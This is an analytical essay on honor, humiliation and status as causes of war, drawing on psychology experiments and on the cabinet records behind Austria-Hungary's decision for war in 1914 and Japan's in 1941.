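An insult can make a person angry, humiliated or both, and the two feelings affect the timing of a fight differently. Angry people blame someone and tend to feel sure of themselves. In the Dutch train experiment, the insulted men with strong honor norms were angrier, less fearful and less resigned. An angry person may attack at worse odds than he would normally accept, partly because he misjudges them. Anger also tends to fade, so a rule that makes people wait until morning will prevent some fights.

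Humiliation makes the victim feel weak, because he knows he couldn't prevent the insult. He may avoid the witnesses, submit, or wait until he is stronger. People often feel anger and shame together. In-Mind's *Honor and Emotion* describes a study in which Pakistanis and European Americans wrote about a time someone insulted their family. The Pakistanis saw a greater threat to their honor and felt more anger and more shame.

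How long a grievance lasts affects when a leader attacks. Suppose winning would give him revenge he values at 1, and fighting would do him 0.4 of harm whether he won or lost. His chance of winning is 50 percent now and will be 70 percent in three years. Attacking now is worth 0.1 to him. If he will care just as much in three years, attacking then is worth 0.3, so he waits. But if he expects to value revenge only half as much by then, attacking later is worth -0.05, so he attacks now. A lasting humiliation can therefore delay a war that passing anger would have started at once. It also makes the peace until then less secure, because the leader is waiting for better odds.

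Russia's behavior before 1914 looks like this kind of delay. In March 1909 Germany demanded that Russia accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Russia was still weak after losing a war to Japan, so it gave in, and many Russians felt humiliated. It then rebuilt its army and refused to back down in the Balkan crisis of 1914. But a government that felt no humiliation would also have yielded when it was weak and stood firm when it was stronger. Researchers have since used data on many conflicts to test whether humiliated states behave differently.

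### From a leader's feeling to a state's act

The fly whisk struck Charles X's consul, so the blow could matter to the king only if he treated an insult to France as an insult to himself. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow describes how this happens in *Why Nations Fight*, an essay for E-IR, an online publisher on international relations. He says that states have no psyches or emotions, but the people who run a state or identify with it do, and they often project their own needs onto it. They feel better about themselves when it wins, and Lebow thinks this vicarious pride is especially strong in an age of nationalism.

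A leader who doesn't feel insulted may still have to respond if the public does. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer used survey experiments and automated text analysis to show that Americans care about their country's reputation but disagree about what harms it. Hawks worry that the country will look inconsistent if it fails to follow through on a threat, while doves worry just as much that it will look belligerent. A president with hawkish supporters therefore risks more by backing down from a threat, and one with dovish supporters may risk more by making it.

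Gottfried and Trager (2016), in *A Preference for War*, found that a leader's popularity is sometimes highest when the two countries split a disputed good equally. People care whether an outcome seems fair as well as how much their country gets. A leader whose public feels this way has a reason to refuse 40 percent of a territory even if war would bring less, but also a reason not to hold out for 60 percent. Gottfried and Trager also found that belligerent language from the foreign leader affects these incentives, so an insult can change which settlements a government can accept without losing public support.

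Threats to people's own standing have a less clear effect on their support for war. In 2013 Robb Willer and colleagues reported that male students became more supportive of the Iraq War after being told that they had scored as feminine on a personality test. Their two experiments included only 40 to 51 men each. Gothreau and Haas (2026), in *A Replication and Extension of Willer et al. (2013), Overdoing Gender*, repeated the test with 2,774 American adults, three-quarters of them men, and found no significant effect on support for war. Neither more believable feedback nor a quiz that threatened people's self-image in a way unrelated to gender had a consistent effect on political attitudes. These results are strong evidence against the 2013 claim, but weaker evidence about public insults, because the participants received a score in an online survey, with no offender to blame and no witnesses.

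Students are also a poor stand-in for cabinets. They are young, they decide alone and within seconds, and little depends on the result. Even Cohen and colleagues warn against treating their experiments as a direct analogy to killings. A furious minister has to persuade colleagues who may not share his fury, and armies take weeks to mobilize, which gives anger time to fade. France invaded Algeria three years after the blow, so anger at it can hardly explain the invasion by itself. But ministers who all identify with their country may all feel insulted at once, and one who urges patience may look like a coward. Unlike duelists, ministers also risk other people's lives more than their own.

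Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) included political and military leaders among its subjects. The later book chapter of the same name explains that he randomly assigned people to think about status before they faced a decision about a failing investment. One experiment asked for a hypothetical choice, and another used an "Island Game" to observe how far people would actually commit themselves. He found that fear of losing status made people more likely to keep investing after losses, but that power protected people from the worst of this effect. Government leaders may therefore handle a threat to their status better than students do.

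Renshon's experiments are more about persisting in a losing course than starting a fight. They may help explain why a government that has staked its standing on a war keeps fighting when it has little chance of winning. To learn whether a leader's concern for honor also affects how wars begin, researchers have to study what governments have done. Dafoe did this by comparing American conflicts under Southern presidents with those under other presidents.

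## Austria-Hungary's decision for war in 1914

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, a much smaller neighbor, on July 28, 1914. About a week later, most of the great powers were fighting. Leaders in Vienna had spoken of prestige and their country's position as a great power, and some historians think only honor can explain a decision that otherwise looks reckless.

The evidence is unusually good because the ministers debated the war in closed meetings and a secretary took minutes, which Miklós Komjáthy published in 1966. The most important are *Protokoll des zu Wien am 7. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, from the meeting at which most ministers came out for war, and *Protokoll des zu Wien am 19. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, from the meeting that fixed the date of the ultimatum. They are summaries, not transcripts. The foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold, heavily corrected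 the draft of the July 7 minutes, and the emperor signed them only on August 16, after the war had begun. They are still better evidence than what the participants wrote later. *Austria-Hungary's Decision for War in 1914* (Kronenbitter 2017) describes how Berchtold began work on an account of the crisis five years afterward and had to ask his former staff what had happened.

Austria-Hungary was a monarchy of about 50 million people and many nationalities. Franz Joseph, of the Habsburg dynasty, had ruled since 1848. The Austrian and Hungarian halves each had a prime minister, but they shared ministers for foreign affairs, war and finance. Several million of the emperor's subjects were South Slavs, mostly Croats, Serbs and Slovenes, and Serbian nationalists hoped to unite them with Serbia.

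### The Balkan crises of 1908 to 1913

In October 1908 the monarchy annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, two provinces it had occupied for thirty years. Serbia protested, but had to accept the annexation the following March after Russia gave in to Germany. Count Aehrenthal, then foreign minister, hoped that successes in the Balkans would raise the monarchy's prestige and revive it at home. After he died in 1912, younger diplomats who admired him tried to persuade his successor, Berchtold, to pursue an equally assertive policy, according to Kronenbitter.

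That autumn Serbia and its allies attacked the Ottoman Empire and drove it out of most of its European territory. Serbia nearly doubled in size. Berchtold insisted on an independent Albania to keep the Serbs away from the Adriatic, and over the winter both Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra troops under arms. Even the heir to the throne, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, usually the strongest opponent of a showdown with Russia, briefly supported a policy that could have led to one. But Germany was reluctant to help, and the government in Vienna sought an agreement with the tsar. In October 1913 Berchtold sent Serbia an ultimatum to withdraw its troops from Albania, and Serbia complied.

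Serbia publicly backed down three times in these years, but the monarchy's leaders still became more willing to fight. Kronenbitter follows the historian Samuel Williamson in calling this a learning process, in which repeated crises convinced them that cooperating with the other powers brought little and that they had to act forcefully. They also worried that their alliances were crumbling. If they had cared mainly about making Serbia back down in public, these successes should have left them more content.

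### The murders and the German assurance

On June 28, 1914, Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Franz Ferdinand and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the Bosnian capital. He had obtained his weapons in Serbia.

Berchtold took the murders partly as a personal failure. Rauchensteiner (2014), in *The First World War*, writes that Berchtold had hoped until June to reach an agreement with Serbia and now felt humiliated. People could call his past policy weak, and he did not want to show weakness again. Leon Biliński, the joint finance minister, and General Oskar Potiorek, the governor of Bosnia, also had personal reasons to want a war, because they shared the blame for the failure to protect the archduke. All three men had lost personal standing with their colleagues and their emperor.

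The Hungarian prime minister, Count István Tisza, warned Franz Joseph on July 1 against letting the foreign ministry push for war. Berchtold first wanted to know what Germany would do. His private secretary, Count Alexander Hoyos, went to Berlin with a letter in which Franz Joseph told Kaiser Wilhelm II that Serbia had to be eliminated as a political force in the Balkans. On July 5 and 6 Wilhelm and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised Germany's unconditional support if the monarchy went to war with Serbia. Wilhelm wrote on a report that "the Serbs must be settled with as soon as possible," a comment reproduced in *Kaiser Wilhelm on Austria's Ultimatum, July 1914*.

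This promise greatly improved the monarchy's prospects. Its generals could not expect to beat Russia and Serbia together without German help. In September 1912 the chief of the general staff, Blasius Schemua, had calculated that a war against Russia alone might not be hopeless. But the Germans had held back in the winter of 1912–13, and Kronenbitter writes that July 1914 looked like an opportunity by comparison.

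### The ministerial council of July 7

The ministers met in Vienna the day after Bethmann Hollweg's assurance. Berchtold asked whether the moment had come to make Serbia harmless for good by a show of force. He admitted that a war with Serbia might lead to one with Russia. But he argued that Russia was working to unite the Balkan states and would turn them against the monarchy when it suited, so the monarchy's position could only get worse. He also argued that if the government did nothing, its own South Slavs and Romanians would take this as weakness and be more drawn to the states across the border. He wanted to strike before that process went too far to stop.

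Tisza disagreed, also for reasons of prestige, security and timing. He would never consent to a surprise attack, because it would badly damage the monarchy's standing in Europe and turn every Balkan state except Bulgaria against it. He wanted to make demands that were hard but possible to meet. If Serbia accepted them, the monarchy could claim a striking diplomatic success and its prestige in the Balkans would rise. If Serbia refused, he too would support war, but only to make Serbia smaller, because he thought Russia would fight to the death to prevent Serbia's destruction.

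He also doubted that time was against the monarchy. He thought Bulgaria might join its alliance with Germany and Italy and force Romania back into line. Trouble in Asia might distract Russia, or a recovered Bulgaria might take revenge on Serbia. France's low birth rate would also let Germany spare more and more troops against Russia. Berchtold answered that Russia's population growth more than made up for France's low birth rate. He conceded that favorable developments were imaginable but feared there was no time to wait for them.

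The war minister, Alexander von Krobatin, agreed with Berchtold that the balance of forces would shift heavily against the monarchy. He also wanted to act soon because Russian units near the border were under strength while soldiers were on harvest leave. Biliński said a decisive struggle would come sooner or later. Karl von Stürgkh, the Austrian prime minister, said the monarchy's interest, standing and continued existence had to decide the matter, and that he would consider the South Slav provinces lost if nothing happened.

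Stürgkh added that a policy of hesitation and weakness might cost them Germany's support later. The fear of losing an ally gives a government a reason to act at once, even if no country's army is growing. In a hypothetical case, the monarchy has a 50 percent chance of winning a large war with German help and a 15 percent chance without it. If the ministers are sure of German help in 1914 but expect only an even chance of it three years later, waiting lowers their chance of victory from 50 percent to 32.5 percent.

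By the end of the morning, everyone except Tisza held that a purely diplomatic success would be worthless, even if it strikingly humiliated Serbia. They wanted demands severe enough that Serbia would predictably refuse, so that the army could settle the question.

Tisza's plan offered the ministers a way to humiliate Serbia without a war, and they turned it down. Their refusal counts strongly against the idea that they went to war to restore their prestige by humbling Serbia. Berchtold explained that earlier successes had raised the monarchy's standing for a while and then made relations with Serbia worse. Biliński said that the ultimatum of 1913 had only increased hatred in Bosnia, where people told each other that the Serbian king would come to free them.

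But the majority did care what others believed about the monarchy's willingness to fight. Krobatin saw a reputation for resolve as a means of keeping the South Slav provinces. He thought people would interpret another diplomatic success as weakness, even though Serbia would be the one to yield. This makes sense if observers had concluded that the monarchy threatened war but never fought. He pointed out that the government had already let two opportunities pass. If it did not react to this provocation, he warned, people in the provinces would see it as weak and the agitation would grow.

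### Tisza gives way

At the meeting, Tisza conceded only that the demands could be very hard, as long as it was not obvious that the government meant them to be unacceptable. Otherwise, he said, the government would have an impossible legal basis for declaring war. He was still holding up the war on July 10, when the German ambassador reported Berchtold's complaint that Tisza wanted them to act "like gentlemen". Wilhelm wrote beside this, "With assassins! After all that has happened! Stupidity!"

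By mid-July Tisza had given in. Rauchensteiner, relying on studies by Norman Stone and F. R. Bridge, considers the German assurance a key reason. Tisza had also feared that Romania would invade Transylvania, a Hungarian region with a large Romanian population. On July 19 the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, told him that the troops staying there could easily put down local unrest and could slow a Romanian army, though not stop it.

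Tisza consented on the condition that the ministers unanimously resolve that the monarchy was not fighting a war of conquest. They did, but left room for border corrections and for giving Serbian land to other states. Komjáthy's introduction to the July 19 minutes notes that Tisza did not mention one of his main reasons, which was his fear that annexing more Slavs would endanger Hungary's dominant position. He explained this fear in detail at a council in October 1915. So a minister could keep an important motive to himself even in a closed meeting, and others may have kept quiet about wounded pride.

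### The ultimatum and the declaration of war

At the same meeting the ministers agreed to deliver the ultimatum on July 23, with a 48-hour deadline. They chose the date because the French president's visit to St. Petersburg would be over by then. Berchtold opposed any further delay because the Germans were getting nervous and news of the plan had already leaked to Rome. Conrad wanted to move quickly because of reports that Serbian divisions were heading north. Neither gave honor as a reason for the timing.

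The ultimatum required the Serbian government to suppress hostile propaganda and to let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an inquiry on its territory. On July 25 Serbia accepted most of the demands but refused to let the officials take part. Its answer hardly mattered, because the monarchy's envoy in Belgrade had been told in early July that he must break off relations "however the Serbs react", as Rauchensteiner recounts. He left the same evening, and three days later Franz Joseph declared war. In his manifesto he told his peoples that he had to take up the sword to defend the monarchy's honor, its standing and power, and the security of its possessions.

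On the day of the declaration, Wilhelm read the Serbian reply and decided that it removed every reason for war. He proposed that the Austro-Hungarian army occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and stop there, which would also give the army the satisfaction its honor required. On July 31, after Russia had begun to mobilize, the ministers in Vienna politely rejected the British government's proposal for mediation. In an editorial comment on *Protokoll des zu Wien, am 31. Juli 1914 abgehaltenen Ministerrates*, Komjáthy mentions the mistaken belief that Russia would stay out of the war after all.

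### The case for honor

In *Going to War in 1914* (1995), the economic historian Avner Offer centered his explanation of the war on honor. He argued that the leaders of 1914 lived by an honor code that helps explain why they took risks a prudent government would not have taken. The events that led Vienna to war resemble a quarrel between gentlemen in which someone from a rival camp commits a public outrage, the injured party demands satisfaction by a fixed date, the reply falls short, and a fight follows.

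The demands fit the comparison with a duel less well. A duelist's second was supposed to seek a settlement, whereas Berchtold and most of his colleagues chose terms that they expected Serbia to refuse. This makes the ultimatum look more like a pretext, as the French demand for an apology from Algiers may have been. Conrad himself rejected the comparison. In his memoirs, *Aus meiner Dienstzeit*, he wrote that the issue had been the very practical importance of a great power's prestige, not a knightly duel with Serbia or punishment for the murders. He thought the monarchy had made its enemies bolder by repeatedly yielding to them. He published this after a lost war and had a reputation to defend, but Krobatin said something similar at the time.

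Historians often quote Conrad for the opposite view. He is supposed to have written to Gina von Reininghaus, whom he later married, that the struggle would be hopeless but they had to fight, because such an old monarchy and such a glorious army could not perish without glory. If he meant this, a lower chance of victory would hardly have deterred him. The letter is known from her memoirs, published two decades later. A similar remark, that the monarchy should at least perish decently if it had to perish, is attributed to Franz Joseph in several wordings and seems to rest on other people's recollections. Both sayings fit the mood that many witnesses described, but neither is strong evidence of why the ministers voted as they did, and nobody spoke this way in the recorded debate on the morning of July 7.

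In *Austria-Hungary and the First World War*, Sked (2014) argues that foreign policy and dynastic honor or prestige caused the war, not a threat from the nationalities inside the monarchy. He calls the decision to go to war "explicable though hardly rational", because the army was unprepared, a world war was likely, and Franz Joseph had earlier learned to live with neighbors who had defeated him.

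The odds were poor. According to figures Sked cites, Germany and Austria-Hungary would have 3.5 million fighting men against at least 5 million from France, Russia and Serbia, and the two allies did not coordinate their armies. Many people could also see what a war with Serbia might set off. The historian Elie Halévy wrote in 1929 that everyone "who chose to know" knew it, a remark quoted in the preface to *1914* (Bischof, Karlhofer and Williamson, 2014).

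But the leaders may have misjudged the odds, or thought the alternative was even worse. Kronenbitter suggests some of both. Recent improvements in the army had raised hopes that it could do its part if Germany did too. He also thinks the leaders focused narrowly on short-term stability at home and on whether the Germans would keep their word, instead of properly assessing the European risks.

### The case for security

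The Harvard historian Albert Bushnell Hart wrote in the *New York Times* five days after the declaration of war that the real cause was Austrian fear of a Serb empire. Several people who helped make the decision gave the same reason. Sked quotes notes in which Leopold von Andrian-Werburg, a diplomat in Berchtold's circle, admitted, "We started the war, not the Germans". Andrian had believed that only a war could save Austria, and that Serbia, Romania and Russia would otherwise force one on it in two or three years, under conditions that made a successful defense far harder.

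Prestige helps explain how a kingdom as small as Serbia could endanger a great power. The historian Steven Beller writes in *1914–1918* (2018) that the emperor and his advisers feared a loss of status and prestige abroad and at home, especially among the South Slavs, and thought this could lead to the monarchy's collapse. On his account, people obeyed the monarchy partly because they expected it to last. If it tolerated the murder of its heir, more of them might conclude that it was finished and turn to Serbia. This concern with standing is instrumental, and Stürgkh's and Krobatin's arguments fit it well.

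The danger may not have been real, which weakens this reading. Sked describes a large body of recent research that stresses how loyal the nationalities were and how little of a crisis they caused before the war. Schools, military service, political compromise and attachment to the old emperor helped hold the monarchy together. It then survived four years of enormous losses before breaking up. Tisza also doubted that Bosnia was beyond repair. He blamed the murders on a police force that had let six or seven known suspects with bombs and revolvers line the archduke's route, and he thought a thorough reform of the administration would help a good deal.

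But the ministers could sincerely fear a collapse that was not coming. Kronenbitter points out that the men who ran foreign and military policy had relatively little contact with domestic debates. Some of what they knew about Bosnia came from Potiorek, who had been calling for a test of strength with Serbia for two years and now had his own negligence to answer for. Kronenbitter also warns against dismissing their diplomatic and military reasoning as a pretext. A mistaken fear explains their behavior as well as a correct one, but it leaves open why they were so ready to believe the worst. Part of the reason may be that diplomats and generals depended on the monarchy being a great power in a way that a farmer in Croatia did not.

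### Why 1914 and not before

In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Jack Levy and William Mulligan raised a problem for most of these explanations. Slowly changing causes cannot explain why the great war came in July 1914 when the crises of the preceding years had ended peacefully. The leaders in Vienna were no less attached to honor in 1912. The problem is just as serious for the security explanation, since Serbia and Russia had been growing stronger for years.

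Levy and Mulligan stress that the murders removed the most influential advocate of peace. Franz Ferdinand disliked the Serbs, but he regularly opposed confronting Russia, and as heir to the throne he could argue with Conrad on at least equal terms. Kronenbitter agrees that his absence mattered, and adds that Tisza and the emperor had both shown they were ready for war in the autumn of 1913. Tisza's objections in July 1914 were therefore only to the method and timing, and once he gave way, nobody thoroughly questioned Berchtold's policy.

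Conrad had called for a war against Serbia for years and thought the best time for one had already passed. In his memoirs he compared a war in 1908–09 to a game with the winning cards on the table, one in 1912–13 to a game with some chances, and the one in 1914 to staking everything on a single bet. His motive hardly changed over these years and by his own estimate the odds got worse, but others came to agree with him.

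The murders were also a greater affront than anything in the earlier crises. The effect of the affront is hard to separate from the murders' other effects, because the same event killed the advocate of peace, outraged the court and gave the government a case to present to Europe. If Franz Ferdinand had died of an illness that June, Berchtold would have faced less opposition at court, but he would have had no grievance to put to Serbia and probably no promise from Berlin. One of the assassins had thrown a bomb at the archduke's car earlier that morning and missed. If they had only wounded him, there would still have been an affront, but he would have been alive to argue against war with Russia. War in July seems less likely in both cases, so the affront and the archduke's absence probably both contributed to the decision for war.

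A constant motive can be necessary for a war even if it does not explain the date. In the earlier bargaining example, a state offered half of a territory would fight if its chance of victory was above 60 percent, or above 45 percent if it cared about standing. Suppose its chance is 40 percent in 1912, when its ally is hesitant, and 50 percent in 1914, when the ally promises full support. Only a state that cared about standing would fight, and only in 1914. The ally's promise explains the date, but it would not have led to war without the concern for standing. Levy and Mulligan's argument therefore limits what honor or a long-standing fear of decline can explain, but does not rule out either as a cause.

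### The defeats of 1859 and 1866

Sked compares 1914 with Franz Joseph's earlier losses. In 1859 Austria demanded that the Italian kingdom of Piedmont disarm, attacked when it refused, and lost Lombardy after France came to Piedmont's aid. After Prussia and Italy defeated him in 1866, Franz Joseph lost Venetia and was shut out of Germany, where his dynasty had been the leading power for centuries. These were larger losses of rank than any Serbia had inflicted by 1914. Yet by 1882 the monarchy was allied with Italy and a Prussian-led Germany. Sked reasons that if Franz Joseph could live with these former enemies, he could have lived with a stronger Serbia.

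The comparison shows that a loss of standing did not have to destroy the monarchy. It less clearly supports honor as the cause of war in 1914, since Franz Joseph presumably cared about honor in 1866 as well. He may have been able to accept the losses of 1859 and 1866 partly because he had fought first. Like a duelist who had fought and lost, an emperor whose army had been beaten could make peace without looking like a coward. If so, the earlier wars resemble 1914 more than they differ from it, especially the war of 1859, which also began with an ultimatum to a smaller neighbor backed by a great power.

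Another answer is security. Prussia took no Austrian land for itself in 1866, and Bismarck, its chief minister, wanted an Austria he could later work with, so Austria's losses had a visible limit. In 1914 Berchtold thought Serbian propaganda was already having an effect as far away as Zagreb and Zadar, so he saw no point at which the losses would stop. The earlier defeats had also weakened the emperor at home. After 1859 he had to accept a parliament, and after 1866 he gave Hungary control of its internal affairs. His ministers therefore had some reason to connect failure abroad with trouble at home. But they could also have learned from these events that such trouble ended in compromise, not collapse, which supports Sked's view that they overreacted.

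A better test of honor is a loss that the monarchy accepted without fighting. In 1912 and 1913, Serbia nearly doubled in size. Austria-Hungary's leaders protested and secured an independent Albania, but they stayed at peace because Germany was unwilling to back a war and Franz Ferdinand soon returned to opposing one. If the monarchy could bear a severe loss of standing then, such a loss can't have been enough to cause war in 1914.

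### What honor is needed to explain

Most of the decision can be explained without honor. Ministers had a reason to attack soon if they believed that Serbia would take their southern provinces, that Russia was growing stronger and that Germany might not offer help again. The German promise, the archduke's death and Tisza's change of mind explain the timing. The terms of the ultimatum suggest a motive other than honor, since its drafters wanted Serbia to refuse.

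Honor is harder to leave out when explaining what the leaders meant by survival. They rarely distinguished between the end of the monarchy and the end of its position as a great power. A smaller or weaker Austria-Hungary, overshadowed by Russia and making concessions to its South Slavs, would have been a bad outcome for them but a possible one, and Franz Joseph had accepted something comparable after 1866. Only a government that valued rank very highly would have risked a European war to avoid this. The leaders valued rank partly because they expected to lose provinces if they lost prestige. The minutes can't show how much they would have valued it if they had been sure of keeping the provinces.

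Security also poorly explains the ministers' behavior in the last days of July. A war with Russia endangered the monarchy more than Serbia did, so a government concerned only with survival should have become more interested in a way out as Russian intervention grew more likely. Wilhelm's proposal would have given it Belgrade and a Serbia that had accepted most of its demands. The ministers may have gone on because they could not bear to back down after declaring war. They may also have thought that Russia was bluffing, or that Germany would never support them again if they hesitated. Kronenbitter writes that they seriously considered German suggestions to negotiate at the end of the month, having seen Germany pull back in the earlier crisis, which suggests that they were still calculating. Concern for standing probably made them less willing to stop, but this is an inference from their actions,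 and the case for it is weaker than the case that they feared decline.

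## Japan's decision for war in 1941

On December 7, 1941, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. Japan's leaders knew that their army had been fighting in China for more than four years without winning, and that the United States had about ten times their industrial capacity. Like the ministers in Vienna in 1914, they feared decline and talked about their country's rank. But they could estimate much more precisely when they would become too weak to fight, because they could measure how much oil they had left.

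Scholars can follow the reasoning of Japan's leaders because records of their meetings survive. The political scientist Nobutaka Ike translated many of them in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The most important ministers settled policy with the army and navy chiefs of staff at "liaison conferences". An imperial conference then approved the result in front of Emperor Hirohito, who seldom spoke. The speeches at imperial conferences were prepared statements supporting a plan the speakers had already agreed on, so they are good evidence of the arguments leaders thought would persuade, but weaker evidence of what each man privately feared.

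### Grievances over rank, 1919–1933

At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Japan sat with the United States, Britain, France and Italy as a great power. Its delegates asked for a clause on racial equality in the covenant of the League of Nations. Most members of the drafting commission voted for it, but President Wilson, who chaired the commission, ruled that it needed unanimous support. In 1922 the Washington naval treaty limited Japan to three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to the United States or Britain. Two years later Congress banned Japanese immigration. A quota like those for European countries would have admitted at most a few hundred Japanese a year, so the ban mattered mainly because it put them in a lower category than Europeans. According to Lumen Learning's open textbook *Fascism in Japan*, many Japanese saw the peace settlement and the naval treaties as a refusal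 to accept their country as an equal.

In 1931 the Japanese army seized Manchuria, in northeastern China, and set up a puppet state there. The League of Nations refused to recognize it, and in 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League.

The political scientist Steven Ward thinks grievances like these pushed Japan toward war. Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues (2019), in *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, discuss his book on rising powers, which introduces the idea of status immobility, a deep pessimism about whether the established powers will ever give one's country the rank it deserves. In his account, this pessimism discredits moderates who want a larger share within the existing order and strengthens hardliners who want to overturn it. Ward considers the motive largely intrinsic because people remain committed to it even when they understand how much they will suffer. A government can't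 change its people's race by building more battleships, and Oh (2025) summarizes Ward's argument that an immovable racial hierarchy releases forces at home that demand a more aggressive foreign policy.

Kanti Bajpai, one of the reviewers, objects that Ward relies on few primary sources for a claim about what people felt. He also raises the old difficulty of distinguishing a desire for status from a desire for security. Timing is another problem, since seventeen years passed between the Immigration Act and Pearl Harbor.

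The old grievance came up in the negotiations of 1941. In June the American government deleted a clause from a draft agreement that would have given Japanese immigrants the same treatment as others. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, one of a series of histories that former Japanese officers wrote for the American occupation authorities, lists this among the main changes to the draft. But when Japan's leaders wrote down their minimum demands in September, they included nothing about immigration or racial equality. They wanted freedom to act in China, an end to American and British military expansion in the region, and supplies. Ward's theory may help explain why men who wanted an empire were in charge by 1941, but it explains much less of what they decided that year.

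### Indochina and the oil embargo

Talks with the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, broke down in June 1941, and Japan lost hope of buying enough oil there. On July 2 an imperial conference approved a move into southern French Indochina. Bases there would let Japan threaten the Dutch colony and put more pressure on China. The conference also declared in its resolution that Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and the United States, although *Period of Tension* interprets this as strong language rather than a decision to fight.

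President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States on July 26. According to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), he wanted to keep some oil flowing so that he could increase the pressure gradually, and he expected that a complete cutoff would lead Japan to invade the Dutch East Indies. But officials who favored harsher sanctions, including Dean Acheson at the State Department, refused every license Japan needed to buy oil. Japan lost about 80 percent of its oil supply. Roosevelt found out in August and let the cutoff continue, for reasons that remain unclear. Acheson thought that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States.

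The former officers disagree about whether Tokyo expected the embargo. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, another history in the series, describes it as a complete surprise to the government and the high command. *Period of Tension* says that both had put the chance of a break in economic relations at 50 percent or less. If Japan's leaders thought the chance was close to even, they took an enormous risk to gain a few airfields and a harbor.

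### The conferences of September to December

On September 6 an imperial conference resolved to finish preparing for war by early October, and to decide on war then if diplomacy seemed unlikely to secure Japan's minimum demands. Teiichi Suzuki, who directed economic planning, warned that the stockpile of liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict controls on civilian use.

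Admiral Osami Nagano made the military case for war in his *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*. He said that Japan's stocks were shrinking every day, while American forces were growing so fast that Japan would find it hard to oppose them by the second half of 1942. He thought Japan could neither invade the United States nor break its will to fight, and that even a great naval victory would not end the war, because the Americans would fall back on their industry. He did not promise victory, saying only that Japan might hold out for a long time if it quickly seized the resources and strategic points of Southeast Asia. After that, he thought, the outcome would depend on national strength and on events elsewhere in the world. He added, "We must avoid any war which can be avoided," but said Japan must not let itself be forced to fight later under extremely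 bad conditions.

Record quotes a very different statement, in which Nagano tells an imperial conference that September that Japan "would rather go down fighting than ignobly surrender". It would be some of the best evidence for honor as a motive. But the only imperial conference that month was on September 6, and the translated text of his speech there, which is almost entirely about supplies and timing, doesn't contain these words. He may have said them in an answer or in private.

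Naval tonnage figures supported his fear of delay. In late 1941 Japan had about 70 percent of the American navy's tonnage. Japanese planners expected this to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944, because Congress had approved a huge shipbuilding program. On September 24 the two chiefs of staff asked the government to choose between peace and war by October 15. They argued, without mentioning honor, that each day's delay weakened Japan and that the weather would affect operations. They also wanted most of the fighting in the south over by mid-March, in case the Soviet Union attacked in the north. The invasion therefore had to start by mid-November.

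The October deadline passed without a decision. According to JACAR, a digital archive of official Japanese documents, the cabinet was split. General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, saw no prospect of a settlement. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, gave no clear opinion and said he would trust Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe's decision. Konoe resigned on October 16 and Tojo replaced him. The new government revoked the September policy and spent the end of the month reconsidering whether to fight.

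On October 30 Suzuki presented estimates of how long Japan's oil would last if war began in early December. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy* gives his figures for the stockpile and for production in the territories Japan planned to capture. Japan would start with 8.4 million tons, not counting what the navy had stored at advanced bases. The consumption figures in the table are calculated from his stockpile and production figures by subtraction.

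| Year of war | Oil from captured fields (tons) | Implied consumption (tons) | Left at end of year (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 850,000 | 6,700,000 | 2,550,000 |
| Second | 2,600,000 | 5,000,000 | 150,000 |
| Third | 5,300,000 | 4,750,000 | 700,000 |

The amount left after two years would have lasted about eleven days at the expected rate of use. Suzuki calculated that if Japan waited until March to attack, it would run short by the middle of the second year and have to stop fighting. The estimates also assumed that Japan could replace the ships it lost, but losses exceeded construction by the end of the second year.

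The imperial conference of November 5 decided to go to war in early December unless negotiations succeeded before December 1. Tojo warned that in two years the armed forces would have no petroleum and ships would stop moving. He feared Japan would become a "third-class nation" if it did nothing. Nagano put the ratio of American to Japanese naval strength at 10 to 7.5, but said 40 percent of the American fleet was in the Atlantic. Japan would therefore have 7.5 against 6 in the Pacific, an advantage that American shipyards would soon eliminate.

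Japan still had two offers to make. Under Plan A, it would withdraw most of its troops from China within two years of a peace there, but keep some in North China, Mongolia and the island of Hainan for a "necessary period". Under the narrower Plan B, both countries would promise not to invade Southeast Asia or the South Pacific, apart from Indochina, where Japan already had troops. The United States would restore trade, supply oil, and stop hindering a peace between Japan and China. In return, Japan would move its troops from southern Indochina to the north. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, objected that Plan B would mean cutting off aid to the Chinese government.

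On November 26 Hull presented American terms, which required Japan to withdraw from both China and Indochina. The next day a liaison conference concluded that war was inevitable, although Japan's leaders had not established whether "China" included Manchuria. Yoshimichi Hara, who presided over the emperor's Privy Council, raised the question at the imperial conference of December 1. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo thought Manchuria was included, but he wasn't sure, because the two governments had not discussed it since April.

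Tojo said that accepting Hull's terms would deprive Japan of its authority and endanger its existence. Hara said that giving in would throw away what Japan had gained since its war with China in 1894 and the achievements of Emperor Meiji, under whom it had become a great power. He was certain of early victories but expected a long war to be extremely difficult. He therefore asked the government to end the war as soon as possible, but nobody voted against it.

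### Why the leaders would not leave China

In September Japan's ambassador in Washington reported that two of the three main disputes were practically settled. The remaining one was the stationing of troops in China.

By the time of Pearl Harbor, the war in China had killed 180,000 Japanese soldiers and wounded 425,000. If the army left without a victory, its leaders would have had to tell their men and the public that these losses had achieved nothing. In Renshon's experiments, fear of losing status made people persist with failing investments, which suggests how the same fear could make a bad war harder to end. Record quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who thinks Japan's goal of dominating East Asia had become a matter of honor and national pride as well as an economic need.

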